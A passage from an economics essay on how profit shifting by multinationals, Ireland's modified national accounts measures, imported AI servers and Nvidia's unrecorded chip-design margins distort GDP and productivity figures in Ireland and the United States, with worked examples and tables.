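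This problem also affects comparisons of productivity in the United States and the euro area that try to show which is gaining more from AI. Hours worked barely respond to Irish medicine exports or intellectual property, so the changes these cause in euro-area GDP pass almost fully into output per hour. CaixaBank Research notes that the European Central Bank's forecasts include a second version of euro-area GDP, which replaces Irish GDP with modified domestic demand, a measure of Irish spending that leaves out much of what multinationals do. That version is a better starting point for comparisons over a quarter or a single year.

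### Other hubs

Income paid abroad is also large in other hub economies, but for different reasons. Equitable Growth's *Ireland's spectacular economic growth reveals a stark truth about corporate tax avoidance* puts national income at 85% of GDP in Ireland and 69% in Luxembourg in 2015. Many of Luxembourg's workers live in France, Belgium or Germany, and their pay counts in its GDP but not its national income, so the lower figure does not mean that Luxembourg has twice as much shifted profit as Ireland.

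Luxembourg's growth estimates have also been more stable than Ireland's. Its statistics office revised annual growth for the first quarter of 2025 by 0.7 percentage points, from −1.9% to −2.6%, Chronicle.lu reported. An AI company that started billing European customers from Luxembourg could still have a large effect on GDP, because Luxembourg's economy is about a seventh the size of Ireland's.

The Netherlands is a hub for payments more than for production. Van de Ven reports in *Measuring GDP in a Globalised World* that its special purpose entities, which multinationals use to hold shares and pass on income, had financial assets worth 350% of Dutch GDP in 2010. They received €117 billion in interest, dividends and similar income and paid out €114 billion. Their value added was −€0.4 billion, so they hardly affected GDP.

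Puerto Rico is closer to the Irish case. American drug companies have long recorded large profits there, and its GNP is roughly 30% below its GDP. Singapore has a similar problem with AI hardware, since sellers bill companies there for chips that go elsewhere.

An AI multinational that passes its dividends through Amsterdam will inflate Dutch income flows but leave Dutch GDP almost unchanged, while one that books its sales and keeps the profit in Dublin will raise Irish GDP and output per hour.

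## Using national measures that strip out multinationals

After the 2015 jump, Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) wanted a measure of the economy that relocated assets could not distort. In September 2016 it convened a review group that included policymakers, business and union representatives, Eurostat and the IMF. The group recommended GNI*, and the CSO published the first figures in July 2017, according to its *Modified Gross National Income at Current and Constant Market Prices*. The office also publishes modified domestic demand (MDD) and a modified current account (CA*). All three measures adjust for intellectual property and leased aircraft, but none excludes the servers that run AI. GNI* and CA* also remove the income of relocated headquarters.

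### What each measure removes

GNI* = GNI − income of redomiciled companies − depreciation on imported research and traded intellectual property − depreciation on leased aircraft

MDD = personal spending + government spending on current goods and services + modified investment

Modified investment = fixed investment − aircraft for leasing − imported research and traded intellectual property

In 2025, MDD consisted of €166.2 billion of personal spending, €61.4 billion of government spending and €73.2 billion of modified investment. Total fixed investment was €145.3 billion, so MDD excluded about half of it. The CSO's *Domestic Demand* release for 2025 also gives a version of MDD that includes changes in stocks. That version grew by 2.8%, compared with 4.7% for the usual one.

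GNI* starts from income instead of spending. The Central Statistics Office's annual accounts show every step from GDP to GNI* and then to net national income (NNI).

| Step, 2025 | € billion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **GDP** | **602.4** | |
| Net income paid abroad | −173.0 | Most of it is profit that belongs to foreign owners |
| EU subsidies less EU taxes | +0.6 | Payments between Ireland and the EU |
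| **GNI** | **430.0** | |
| Income of redomiciled companies | −16.3 | The companies are Irish mainly on paper |
| Depreciation on imported research and traded intellectual property | −69.4 | No resident receives it |
| Depreciation on leased aircraft | −10.3 | The aircraft mostly fly elsewhere |
| **GNI\*** | **334.0** | |
| Income of redomiciled companies, added back | +16.3 | NNI is a standard measure and keeps it |
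| All other depreciation | −46.5 | Replacing worn-out assets is a cost, not income |
| **NNI** | **303.8** | |

A redomiciled company is a multinational that has its headquarters in Ireland but is managed and operates mostly abroad. Unlike a subsidiary, it has no foreign parent to which statisticians can credit its profit. Its investors also take much of their return as capital gains, which are not income in the national accounts (Fitzgerald and O'Shea 2026, *The Irish economy in the 2020s*). The profit therefore stays in Irish GNI unless statisticians remove it.

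Depreciation on intellectual property matters most. It rose from €5.1 billion in 2014 to €30.1 billion in 2015, according to the CSO's 2019 figures. In current prices, GNI rose by 23% that year, GNI* by 9% and NNI by 7%.

The same item had the opposite effect in 2025, when it fell by €15.3 billion, mostly because of a drop in manufacturing. When a foreign-owned patent stops depreciating, its owner's recorded profit rises by the same amount and flows abroad, so GNI falls although residents earn as much as before. This is one reason GNI grew by only 0.4% in current prices in 2025 while GNI* grew by 3.8%. Using GNI to correct Irish GDP would have overstated growth in 2015 and understated it in 2025.

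The current account is the balance of a country's trade, income and transfers with the rest of the world. The modified version combines the adjustments in the other two measures:

CA* = current account − the three deductions in GNI* + the two deductions in modified investment

The last term is positive because Ireland imports most of the intellectual property that MDD leaves out, and those imports lower the ordinary balance. For 2025 the formula gives €48.28 billion − €96.04 billion + €72.06 billion = €24.30 billion, which matches the official €24.3 billion in the CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025 (ANA 2025)* (2026).

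The formula gives about €26.9 billion for 2024. The ordinary surplus fell by about half, from €95.8 billion in 2024 to €48.3 billion in 2025. The CSO attributed the fall to companies selling large amounts of intellectual property abroad in 2024 and buying large amounts in 2025. The modified surplus fell by less than €3 billion.

### How an imported server gets through

Suppose a foreign-owned company in Ireland imports €1 billion of AI servers. Investment and imports both rise by €1 billion, so GDP does not change in the year of purchase. MDD counts spending without subtracting imports, and it does not exclude servers, so it rises by the full €1 billion, or 0.3%.

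An imported AI model would count as traded intellectual property, which MDD leaves out. If a company spends €1 billion on an imported model and €1 billion on the chips to run it, MDD would include only the chips.

The servers then lose €250 million of value in each of the next four years. Suppose they earn €350 million a year after electricity and other purchases. Irish staff receive €20 million of this, which leaves a profit of €80 million after depreciation. The company pays 15% of the profit, or €12 million, in Irish tax, and the remaining €68 million belongs to its foreign parent.

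| Direct effect (€ million) | Year of purchase | Each of the next four years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDD | +1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| GDP | 0 | +350 | 1,400 |
| GNI and GNI* | 0 | +282 | 1,128 |
| NNI | 0 | +32 | 128 |

GNI* includes this depreciation because servers are not on the list of assets whose depreciation it removes. In 2025 GNI* left out €79.8 billion of depreciation on intellectual property and leased aircraft, out of a national total of €126.2 billion. Depreciation on everything else, from houses to computers, stays in GNI* even when the owner is foreign. In the example, €250 million of the €282 million that GNI* records as Irish income is depreciation on a foreign company's servers.

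NNI rises by €32 million, which is what Irish staff and the Irish government receive. This figure does not depend on how long statisticians think servers last, as long as they use the same estimate of depreciation when they calculate the foreign owner's profit. If they assume a longer life, depreciation is lower but the owner's profit is higher by the same amount, and they subtract both.

A different contract would change GNI* as well. Suppose the parent keeps the servers on its own books and leases them to the Irish company from year to year for €330 million. The lease payments are an import of services, so the Irish company's value added is only its €20 million of pay. MDD does not rise when the servers arrive, and GDP, GNI* and NNI each rise by €20 million a year. The same servers add €282 million to GNI* under the earlier contract and €20 million under this one, while NNI differs between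 the two by only the €12 million of tax.

One order of this size would barely change Irish national income, but a large building programme would have a noticeable effect. Foreign-owned servers worth €10 billion would add €2.5 billion of depreciation a year to GNI*, raising it by about 0.75%, for as long as their owners kept replacing them.

CA* can help to identify the problem. It does not exclude the servers either, so importing them lowers it by €1 billion in the year of purchase. When MDD rises sharply and CA* falls by a similar amount, much of the extra spending probably went on imports, although a surge in purchases of foreign cars would produce the same pattern.

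### AI hardware in the Irish figures

The Irish Department of Finance has warned that data centres can distort MDD. In June 2026, it reported that imports of AI-related goods had risen sharply between mid-2025 and early 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Employment boost from data centres 'relatively limited'*. The increase was consistent with a rise in modified spending on machinery and equipment at the end of 2025, and the department thought companies were equipping new data centres or upgrading old ones.

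The department noted that companies had probably imported much of this capital and that the centres would employ few people. It argued that if one capital-intensive industry with little connection to the rest of the economy could move even MDD, readers should be cautious about using MDD as an indicator of domestic activity. It also expected exports of computer services to rise as the new capacity came into use, as in the later years of the server example.

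Before this warning, the finance minister, Simon Harris, had said in gov.ie's *Tánaiste welcomes continued solid performance of domestic economy in Q3* (2025) that annual MDD growth of 5% might be overstated.

In the 2025 accounts, MDD growth depended heavily on investment. Modified investment was less than a quarter of MDD in 2024, but it grew by 11.3% in 2025 and contributed 2.6 points of MDD's 4.7% growth. If modified investment had grown only as fast as personal spending, MDD would have grown by about 2.7%.

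*Quarterly Economic Commentary, Spring 2026* (Barrett, O'Toole and O'Shea, 2026) describes a jump in modified investment in information and communications technology. In *Multinational investment a roaring success but Ireland needs stronger domestic performance*, the economist David McNamara also points to very strong physical investment by multinationals.

AI hardware does not account for all of this. Modified investment includes house building, and Irish completions rose from just over 30,000 in 2024 to 36,248 in 2025, according to Barrett and colleagues. Most of the rise in modified investment also came before the surge in AI imports that the Department of Finance described. In the CSO's *Domestic Demand* release for the second quarter of 2026, modified investment rises from €15.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to €18.1 billion in the second quarter of 2025, then more slowly to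 €19.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. AI servers probably contributed more to the later, smaller rise than to the earlier one.

In the second quarter of 2026, modified investment fell by 5.2%, which made MDD shrink by 0.8% even though personal spending grew by 1.0%. A pause in equipping data centres would have this effect, but so would a pause in any other large investment programme. Barrett and colleagues had forecast in March that modified investment would hardly grow in 2026 and that MDD growth would slow to 2.1%.

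Analysts can check whether equipment is behind a change in MDD by looking at the CSO's separate figures for the components of modified investment. Leaving out all machinery and equipment removes servers, but also tractors and hospital scanners, so it is better to quote growth both with and without that category.

### Net national product by industry

Fitzgerald and O'Shea, who work at Dublin's Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI), prefer a measure that starts from output and removes all depreciation. They call it adjusted net national product (NNP):

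Adjusted NNP = GDP − product taxes + product subsidies − depreciation − multinationals' profits + the Irish corporation tax on those profits + other net income from abroad, excluding redomiciled companies

NNP is close to NNI, apart from some taxes and subsidies and the income of redomiciled companies. Its advantage is that researchers can divide it by industry and between Irish-owned and foreign-owned companies. AI servers owned by a foreign company would add only pay and corporation tax to NNP, as they would to NNI.

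Fitzgerald and O'Shea find that foreign-owned companies' share of NNP rose from 19.7% in 2013–2018 to 29.0% in 2019–2024. Much of the increase came from windfall corporation tax, meaning receipts that official estimates treat as unrelated to activity in the domestic economy. These receipts averaged €1.2 billion a year in the earlier period and €8.7 billion in the later one, when NNP averaged €191 billion. Excluding the windfall, NNP grew by an average of 3.6% a year between 2019 and 2024, rather than 4.8%.

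The change is larger in information and communication, where an AI boom would be most visible. The contribution of foreign-owned companies there grew by 15.8% a year with the windfall and 5.4% without it. Irish-owned companies in the same industry grew by 6.7% either way.

Employment grew by 3.4% a year over the same period. Subtracting it gives a rough figure for growth per worker.

| Average annual growth, 2019–2024 | Total | Per worker (approximate) |
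|---|---|---|
| GDP | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| GNI* | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Adjusted NNP | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| MDD, including stocks | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Adjusted NNP without windfall tax | 3.6% | 0.2% |

Over five years, GDP per worker grew by about 14%, while NNP per worker excluding the windfall grew by about 1%. Economists need an earlier trend to measure any later effect of AI against, and the choice of measure alone can change that trend by more than 2 percentage points a year.

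Windfall tax is real income for Ireland, so leaving it out makes sense only when measuring how much people in Ireland produce. Shifted profit enters NNI only through this tax. If multinationals booked another €10 billion of profit in Ireland and paid 15% tax on it, NNI would rise by €1.5 billion, or 0.5%, without any change in the work done in Ireland.

The industry figures depend on several assumptions. Fitzgerald and O'Shea assign half of the windfall to manufacturing and half to information and communication. They also had to move a large amount of tax from finance to manufacturing, because tax records classify a payment by the business of the subsidiary that pays it, and that subsidiary is often a group's finance company. The growth rates also depend on which price index they use. They suggest that the CSO could do the work better, because it has company data that it cannot publish.

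### Objections and the case for NNI

GNI* and MDD are Irish inventions. The Department of Finance's *GDP and Modified GNI* describes GNI* as an attempt to control for part of the effect of globalisation, and notes that Ireland's legal obligations, such as the EU's fiscal rules, still depend on the standard measures. Both measures can be compared with another country's figures only if someone makes the same adjustments there. MDD also measures spending, so dividing it by hours worked does not give labour productivity. An imported server would raise the result even if nobody in Ireland used it.

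NNI avoids these problems because it is part of the standard national accounts, and any country that estimates its depreciation can calculate it. The Central Statistics Office calls it an internationally comparable measure of activity that excludes the effects of globalisation. Fitzgerald and O'Shea report that statistical offices are moving towards recommending NNI over GNI for comparing growth between countries, since depreciation is a cost of production. In the OECD data they use, Irish NNI per head has gradually approached the American level and the Netherlands has followed a similar path, while Germany and the UK have fallen behind. Irish income per worker has risen much less than income per head, which means much of the improvement came from more people having jobs.

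But NNI includes the profits of redomiciled companies, which rose from €11.8 billion in 2024 to €16.3 billion in 2025. Subtracting them reduces Irish NNI for 2025 to €287.5 billion and its growth in current prices from 5.0% to 3.5%. An AI company that moved its headquarters to Ireland could raise Irish NNI in the same way without moving its engineers. GNI* would exclude that company's profits, but it includes foreign-owned servers. For Ireland, NNI less redomiciled income avoids both problems.

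Another objection is that the adjusted figures change too much after publication.

| Real growth | First or early estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| MDD, third quarter of 2025 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| MDD, first quarter of 2026 | 0.6% | 0.3%, then 1.4% |
| GNI*, 2022 | 6.7% | 3.3%, then 4.6% |
| GNI*, 2024 | 4.8% | 6.4% |

The CSO's *Domestic Demand* release for the third quarter of 2025 showed modified investment growing 8.3% in that quarter. The September 2026 figures show almost no growth that quarter and put most of the year's increase in the first half. Alliance News' *Irish first-quarter economic slide less harsh than estimated* (2026) reported the first change to the early 2026 figure. The annual GNI* estimates come from successive CSO releases, except the 3.3%, which Fitzgerald and O'Shea used. Revisions of about 2 points are larger than any effect AI is likely to have had on these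 totals in a single year.

Annual MDD is more reliable than the quarterly figures. The estimate of its growth in 2025 changed only from 4.9% in March 2026 to 4.7% in July, a far smaller revision than the one to GDP. Averages over several years are more reliable still. Fitzgerald and O'Shea found that adjusted NNP, NNI, GNI* and MDD each grew by an average of between 4.1% and 4.3% a year over the 11 years to 2024, against 7.9% for GDP. In 2021 alone, growth in the same four measures ranged from 7.8% to 19.2%. A gain from AI would have to last several years to show clearly in these averages.

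The national measures also remove real activity, an objection that has no good answer. Suppose staff in a foreign-owned factory in Cork use AI to produce 10% more, their pay doesn't change, and the parent company keeps the gain. GDP and output per hour correctly rise. GNI* and NNI rise only by the additional Irish tax. MDD leaves out the factory's exports, so it doesn't rise until somebody in Ireland spends more. All three measures would respond the same way if the factory's extra profit had come from a new licence instead.

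NNI is still the right measure of what Irish residents gain from the factory, but none of the three measures captures how much the staff's work has improved. Separating Irish-owned from foreign-owned companies helps a little, because Irish-owned companies keep more of their gains in Ireland and have less reason to shift profits in from abroad. If AI raised productivity across the economy, net output per worker should also rise in Irish-owned professional services. Fitzgerald and O'Shea already report figures for that group separately, but their data end in 2024, before most of the current investment in AI.

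## Estimating the AI output missing from American statistics

Ireland's modified measures remove output that multinationals record in Ireland but mostly produce elsewhere. Much of that output comes from American research, and official American statistics don't add it back. Researchers have estimated the missing amount by dividing each multinational's worldwide profit among countries according to where its staff and sales are.

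### Dividing profit by formula

Guvenen, Mataloni and colleagues (2022), in *Offshore Profit Shifting and Aggregate Measurement*, studied American multinationals from 1982 to 2016. They set aside the location each group had chosen for its profit and divided the worldwide total with a formula:

Country's share of profit = ½ × its share of the group's pay + ½ × its share of the group's sales to outside customers

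Payroll is much harder than a patent to move between countries. Sales between subsidiaries don't count, because the group sets their prices.

Suppose an American group makes $100 million of profit and records $60 million of it in an Irish subsidiary.

| | United States | Ireland | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded profit ($ million) | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Pay ($ million) | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Outside sales ($ million) | 300 | 100 | 400 |
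| Share of pay | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Share of outside sales | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Share of profit under the formula | 85% | 15% | 100% |
| Reassigned profit ($ million) | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The formula moves $45 million of profit to the United States, which raises American GDP and lowers Irish GDP by that amount. American GNI stays the same because it already includes the subsidiary's $60 million as income from abroad. After the adjustment, $45 million of this counts as American exports, which reduces the trade deficit by the same amount. The other $15 million is still income from abroad.

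In this example, three-quarters of the subsidiary's profit belongs to the United States. Guvenen and colleagues estimate that the average share for 1982–2016 was 38% of the income from US direct investment abroad, meaning the profit foreign subsidiaries earn for American owners. Shifted profit grew rapidly from the mid-1990s to 2010 and then waned.

*Multinational Profit Shifting and Measures Throughout Economic Accounts* (Bruner, Rassier and Ruhl) applied an earlier version of the method to the American accounts for 2014. The adjustment raised measured GDP by 1.5%, or about $260 billion, and operating surplus (roughly profit before interest and tax) by 3.5%. It lowered income from abroad by 33.5%. Pay doesn't change when profit moves into GDP, so labour's share of income falls. If GDP were 1.5% higher, a labour share of 60% would become 59.1%.

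### What it does to productivity growth

The adjustment raises the level of output per hour in every year, but it raises productivity growth only while the missing share of output is growing. If missing output goes from 0.5% to 1.5% of GDP over ten years, published growth is too low by about 0.1 percentage points a year. If the share then stays at 1.5%, published growth is accurate, although the published level is still too low.

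Guvenen and colleagues found that adjusting for offshore profit shifting raised measured productivity growth in the late 1990s and early 2000s. An earlier version of the paper, *Offshore Profit Shifting and Domestic Productivity Measurement* (Guvenen and Ruhl, 2018), reported larger effects of about 0.1 percentage points a year for 1994–2004 and 0.25 for 2004–2008, with little effect after 2008.

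The effect is larger in research-intensive industries. The adjustment in *Offshore Profit Shifting and Domestic Productivity Measurement* (Mataloni, Ruhl and colleagues, 2016), a preliminary version of the same project, added 5.1 percentage points to these industries' cumulative productivity growth between 1973 and 2014. It added 4.5 points in research-intensive industries related to information technology. Most of the adjustment in this version came after 2004, but the published paper emphasises earlier years, so the timing is less certain than the general pattern.

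The researchers set out to test whether profit shifting explained the American productivity slowdown. Labour productivity growth fell from 2.2% a year in 2000–04 to 0.63% in 2004–07, according to the preliminary version. Even the larger 2018 adjustments would remove only about a tenth of that fall. Because this earlier search found only a small part of the missing growth, it gives a reason for caution about expecting to find a hidden American AI boom in foreign subsidiaries.

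### Where the formula goes wrong for AI

The formula's result for Microsoft depends heavily on the sales half. In the year to June 2025, the group recorded about $47 billion of its $124 billion profit in Ireland, where it had 2.9% of its staff. Microsoft Ireland Operations had revenue equal to about 33% of the group's sales. If all of that revenue came from outside customers, and if Ireland's share of staff is close to its share of pay, the formula would give Ireland 18% of the profit, or $22 billion.

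But most of that company's customers are outside Ireland. If sales were instead assigned to the customers' countries, and Irish customers bought 1% of Microsoft's products, Ireland would get 2% of the profit, or about $2.4 billion. Estimates of the profit shifted into Ireland therefore range from $25 billion to $45 billion, depending on the definition of "sales". Under the customer-based definition, much of the difference would go to countries such as Germany and Japan, not to the United States.

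The half of the formula based on pay has problems too. Suppose an AI lab pays its researchers in California $300 million and its sales staff in London the same amount, and the London office signs the contracts for 60% of sales. The formula gives Britain 55% of the profit from a model that the researchers in California built. If the lab's share price then doubles and the researchers' share awards count as pay, California's portion rises even though the model is the same.

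The formula also has no term for compute. Analysts could add terms for research spending and data centres, but multinationals can choose which subsidiary pays for these, so the new terms would be easier to manipulate than payroll.

Suppose an AI lab loses $100 million worldwide, and its Irish company earns a cost-plus profit of $1 million and has 10% of the group's pay and sales. The formula assigns Ireland a $10 million loss instead of the $1 million profit, which moves $11 million of output to the United States. But part of the lab's loss is investment in new models, which an analyst should add back to the group's profit before dividing it between countries.

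The formula works best for a mature group whose staff and customers are in the same places as its research. It can still show that a hub's profit is far out of line with its activity. I would not trust it to estimate the American share of an AI lab's output to within 10 or 20%.

### Evidence since 2016

The published estimates stop before the 2017 US tax law and before AI labs had much revenue. *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting by US Multinational Companies?* (Javier Garcia-Bernardo, Petr Janský and Gabriel Zucman, 2022) found that the share of profit that American multinationals book abroad fell by 3 to 5 percentage points after the law, largely because a few big companies moved intellectual property home. American multinationals still booked about half of their foreign profit in tax havens.

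More of the money appears to have been coming back since then. American exports of intellectual property, which are mostly royalties, rose by about $45 billion between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). About 65% of the increase, roughly $29 billion or 0.1% of American GDP, came from tax havens such as Ireland, Switzerland and Luxembourg. Some of it may pay for new American technology, and some may be profit that groups used to leave in the hub.

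Moving profit back to the United States can create a false AI effect there, just as moving it out can in Ireland. If Microsoft brought home the rights that earn its Irish research company about $41 billion a year, American GDP would rise by a little over 0.1% even though nobody worked differently.

### AI investment and imported hardware

Most of the debate about AI and American growth concerns spending on chips and data centres. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025. Paul Krugman wrote that AI was driving "most, possibly all" of recent growth. Carpinelli and colleagues cite both and argue that AI's contribution was smaller, because American companies import much of the hardware.

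An imported server adds to investment, but the same amount is subtracted as imports, so GDP doesn't change. It is therefore misleading to say that imports reduce growth, as PBS did when it reported that they had "sliced" 1.64 points off growth in the second quarter of 2026. The same goods had also added to consumption, investment or stocks.

In early 2025, technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to annualised American growth. Carpinelli and colleagues put the contribution at 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports.

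| Contribution to annualised US growth in 2025 (percentage points) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology investment less technology imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Consumer spending | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| **GDP growth** | **−0.6** | **3.8** | **4.3** |

Oliver Allen of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics reached a similar result. He told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth in those three quarters.

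On these figures, net technology investment accounted for a little over a quarter of growth in the first half of 2025, compared with Furman's 92%. Most of the gap comes from imports, but growth was also weak in that half-year, which makes any given contribution a larger share of the total. Percentage points of growth are therefore better than shares for comparing quarters.

Carpinelli and colleagues also measured the technology sector by its output. Computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design together added 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40% of growth in that half-year. These figures include sales by data centres already in operation, which the investment figures leave out, but also much ordinary computing.

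### Estimates for 2026

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the result was about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026. Without the 0.45 points subtracted for net computer imports, it would have been about 1.2.

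Some imported computers go to households, so Soto and colleagues don't subtract all of them. They use the share of capital goods in imports:

Weight = capital goods imports ÷ (capital goods imports + consumer goods imports)

Servers make up much of the recent increase in computer imports, and households don't buy servers, so this probably subtracts too little. If the weight were 60%, for example, subtracting the full amount would raise the deduction from 0.45 to 0.75 points and reduce AI's contribution to 0.43. Soto and colleagues point out other errors in both directions. Their power category includes electrical work unrelated to AI, but they leave out networking equipment because it is grouped with mobile phone and broadcasting equipment.

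Knightley's analysis for the bank ING, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, compares growth over a full year, which smooths out some of the quarterly swings. In the second quarter of 2026, technology investment, broadly defined, accounted for 50% of annual growth. Counting only computers and software gave 44%, and subtracting net imports gave 36%. Knightley estimates AI's share at about a third, since some of this spending isn't for AI.

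The estimate can change quickly, as it did for the third quarter. The first official estimate put growth at 3.4%, with investment in information processing equipment rising at a 37.4% annual rate (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) used the second release to compare computer and software investment with imports of computers and semiconductors. The BEA had revised both up, and they were about the same size, so the net contribution was close to zero.

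That probably understates AI's contribution in the quarter. Importers were rushing to beat a tariff due on 4 December, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) identified inventories as the biggest change from the previous quarter. Chips waiting in a warehouse count as inventories, so an analyst who subtracts chip imports but counts only fixed investment makes AI's contribution too small.

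Some chips also enter the United States twice, first from Asia and then from Mexico, where manufacturers assemble them into servers. A chip that enters at $40,000, leaves at $40,000 and returns in a $50,000 server adds $90,000 to gross imports but $50,000 to net imports, so analysts should use the net figure.

Using different price indexes for investment and imports can also distort the estimate. Computer prices rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter after years of falling, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026). Suppose spending on imported servers rises from $100 billion to $120 billion. If the price index for investment rises by 13% and the one for imports by 5%, real investment is $106 billion and real imports are $114 billion. AI then seems to subtract $8 billion from real GDP, although the true effect is zero.

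### Chip designers without factories

Subtracting imports is correct only if the import price reflects only foreign production, but much of the price of AI chips reflects American production. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays companies such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them, and keeps the profit. Statisticians call such a company a factoryless goods producer, which *A Portrait of US Factoryless Goods Producers* (2023) defines as a business that outsources the physical work but keeps the intellectual property and controls sales.

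Epoch AI, a research institute, gives an example with invented prices. Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker then sells the chip, installed in a server, to an American data centre for $50,000.

| $ per chip | Current US accounts | With Nvidia's sale recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data centre | +50,000 | +50,000 |
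| Exports less Nvidia's payments abroad | 0 | +30,000 |
| Imports of the finished server | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| **US GDP** | **0** | **+30,000** |

Nvidia's $30,000 disappears because the accounts subtract it as part of the import but never add it as an export. Carpinelli and colleagues suspected that official figures might miss this income if they did not fully record it as exports of services. Epoch AI searched the trade categories and found it in none of them:

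- Customs records cover goods that cross the American border, and these chips are already abroad when Nvidia sells them.
- Royalty figures miss it because TSMC doesn't pay for the designs. The money goes from Nvidia to TSMC.
- Service exports miss it because Nvidia sells a physical chip.
- "Merchanting", the category for goods that a company buys and resells abroad, covers only goods resold in the same condition. Contractors package Nvidia's chips between purchase and sale.

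International rules call for recording such a sale as a goods export, as if the chip had passed through Nvidia's premises in the United States. The 2025 edition is more explicit about this than its predecessor. The BEA told Epoch AI that it lacks the information to do this because customs documents don't cover these sales. It had already decided against the change in 2014, after critics objected that counting goods made overseas as American exports would interfere with efforts to promote domestic manufacturing. The problem predates AI. *Global Value Chains and the Missing Exports of the United States* (Xing, 2019) makes a similar argument about American companies that sell foreign-assembled products abroad.

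Epoch AI also suggests recording the margin as an export of intellectual property. This would avoid treating Taiwanese factories as American, but it would break the international rules.

### How much is missing

Nvidia earned about $120 billion before tax in the United States between January 2025 and January 2026. Epoch AI uses the company's American operating profit as a stand-in for the missing output, and estimates that official figures have recently understated annual growth in both GDP and output per hour by about 0.3 percentage points. If Nvidia's profit kept growing exponentially, the gap would approach 2 points a year by the end of 2028, but competitors could easily cut its margins before then.

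The current estimate may be too high, because some chips may enter the United States at cost, and their margin would then appear in GDP when Nvidia sells them. It could also be too low, because operating profit leaves out Nvidia's American costs of coordinating production. Chip design costs are not missing, because the accounts already count them as investment in research.

The estimate also covers data centres outside the United States. When a Mexican company builds servers for a customer in France, the chips may never enter the United States, but American GDP still leaves out Nvidia's margin. Subtracting imports does not cause this part of the missing output.

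Nvidia's profit appears in gross domestic income (GDI), which measures the American economy by adding up incomes. On its own, the missing margin would make GDI larger than GDP. But GDI was 0.9% below GDP in the first quarter of 2026 because of other errors, such as unreported income, so comparing the two totals can't reveal the missing margin.

Taiwan follows the ownership rule and records only what Nvidia pays its contractors, so Nvidia's margin is missing from Taiwanese GDP as well. Unlike shifted profit, which other countries' accounts still include, this margin is missing from the world total.

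Israel's statistics office does record such income, as "production abroad", which has reached 25.4 billion shekels. Nvidia accounts for 90% of it, according to Calcalist's *Nvidia accounts for 90% of Israel’s production abroad*. Without production abroad, the Israeli economy grew by only 1% over six months. Adding Nvidia's margin to American GDP would make the total more accurate but less useful as a guide to what most American workers produce, so the BEA would do well to publish the margin separately, as Israel does.

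### Keeping the corrections apart

It is easy to confuse subtracting imports with restoring missing output, but they change different things.

| Correction | Published US GDP | AI's apparent contribution to US growth | Other countries' GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract imported AI hardware | No change, since GDP already excludes imports | Falls | No change |
| Add chip designers' missing margin | Rises | Rises while the margin is growing | No change where accounts follow ownership |
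| Reassign shifted profit | Rises | Rises only if shifted AI profit is growing | Falls by the same amount |

The chip and profit corrections can both apply to the same company. Epoch AI uses only the profit that Nvidia books in the United States, and the formula moves profit from foreign subsidiaries, so the two don't overlap. But an analyst who reassigned Nvidia's worldwide profit to the United States and then added its whole chip margin would count some profit twice.

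Soto and colleagues estimate that net AI investment accounted for 0.73 of the 2.1 points of growth in the first quarter of 2026, or 35%. Adding Epoch AI's 0.3 points for Nvidia's missing chip margin to both figures gives roughly 1.0 out of 2.4, or 43%. That sum attributes all of the missing margin to AI, although some of it comes from chips for games and other uses.

This calculation can't yet include shifted profit, because the formula-based estimates of it end in 2016. It's also unclear whether correcting for it would raise or lower recent growth. If American multinationals have been bringing profit home since 2016, the correction would raise the level of US output but lower its recent growth.

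## Locating chips and computing capacity

Nvidia's chips often travel between countries where the company neither designs them nor books its profit. As a result, part of its margin is missing from American GDP, and its sales figures are a poor guide to where the chips end up. For example, a Taiwanese company building AI servers for an American cloud provider might have Nvidia invoice its purchasing office in Singapore for the chips, then assemble the servers in Mexico. The servers might then go to the cloud provider's data centre in Ireland, and a French company might rent them over the internet.

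| Kind of location | Country | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Billing address | Singapore | Nvidia's revenue by country until 2025 |
| Headquarters of Nvidia's direct customer | Taiwan | Nvidia's revenue by country now |
| Delivery of the chips | Mexico | Mexican customs data |
| Delivery of the servers | Ireland | Irish customs data |
| Headquarters of the servers' owner | United States | Company accounts |
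| Remote use | France | Usually only the cloud provider's records |

Electricity planners in Ireland need to know where the servers are, while officials enforcing export controls may care more about who rents them. Nvidia's figures would attribute the chip sale to Singapore or Taiwan, where neither the servers nor the user is located.

### Nvidia's revenue by country

In the year to 26 January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, of Nvidia's revenue, but shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue, according to Nvidia's (2025) annual report. At least $21 billion of the products billed there therefore went elsewhere. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing.

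In February 2025, a Singaporean minister said physical deliveries to Singapore made up under 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Singapore's share by billing address was about 22% in one quarter of that financial year, according to TrendForce, and 22% again in the quarter to July 2025, according to Wccftech.

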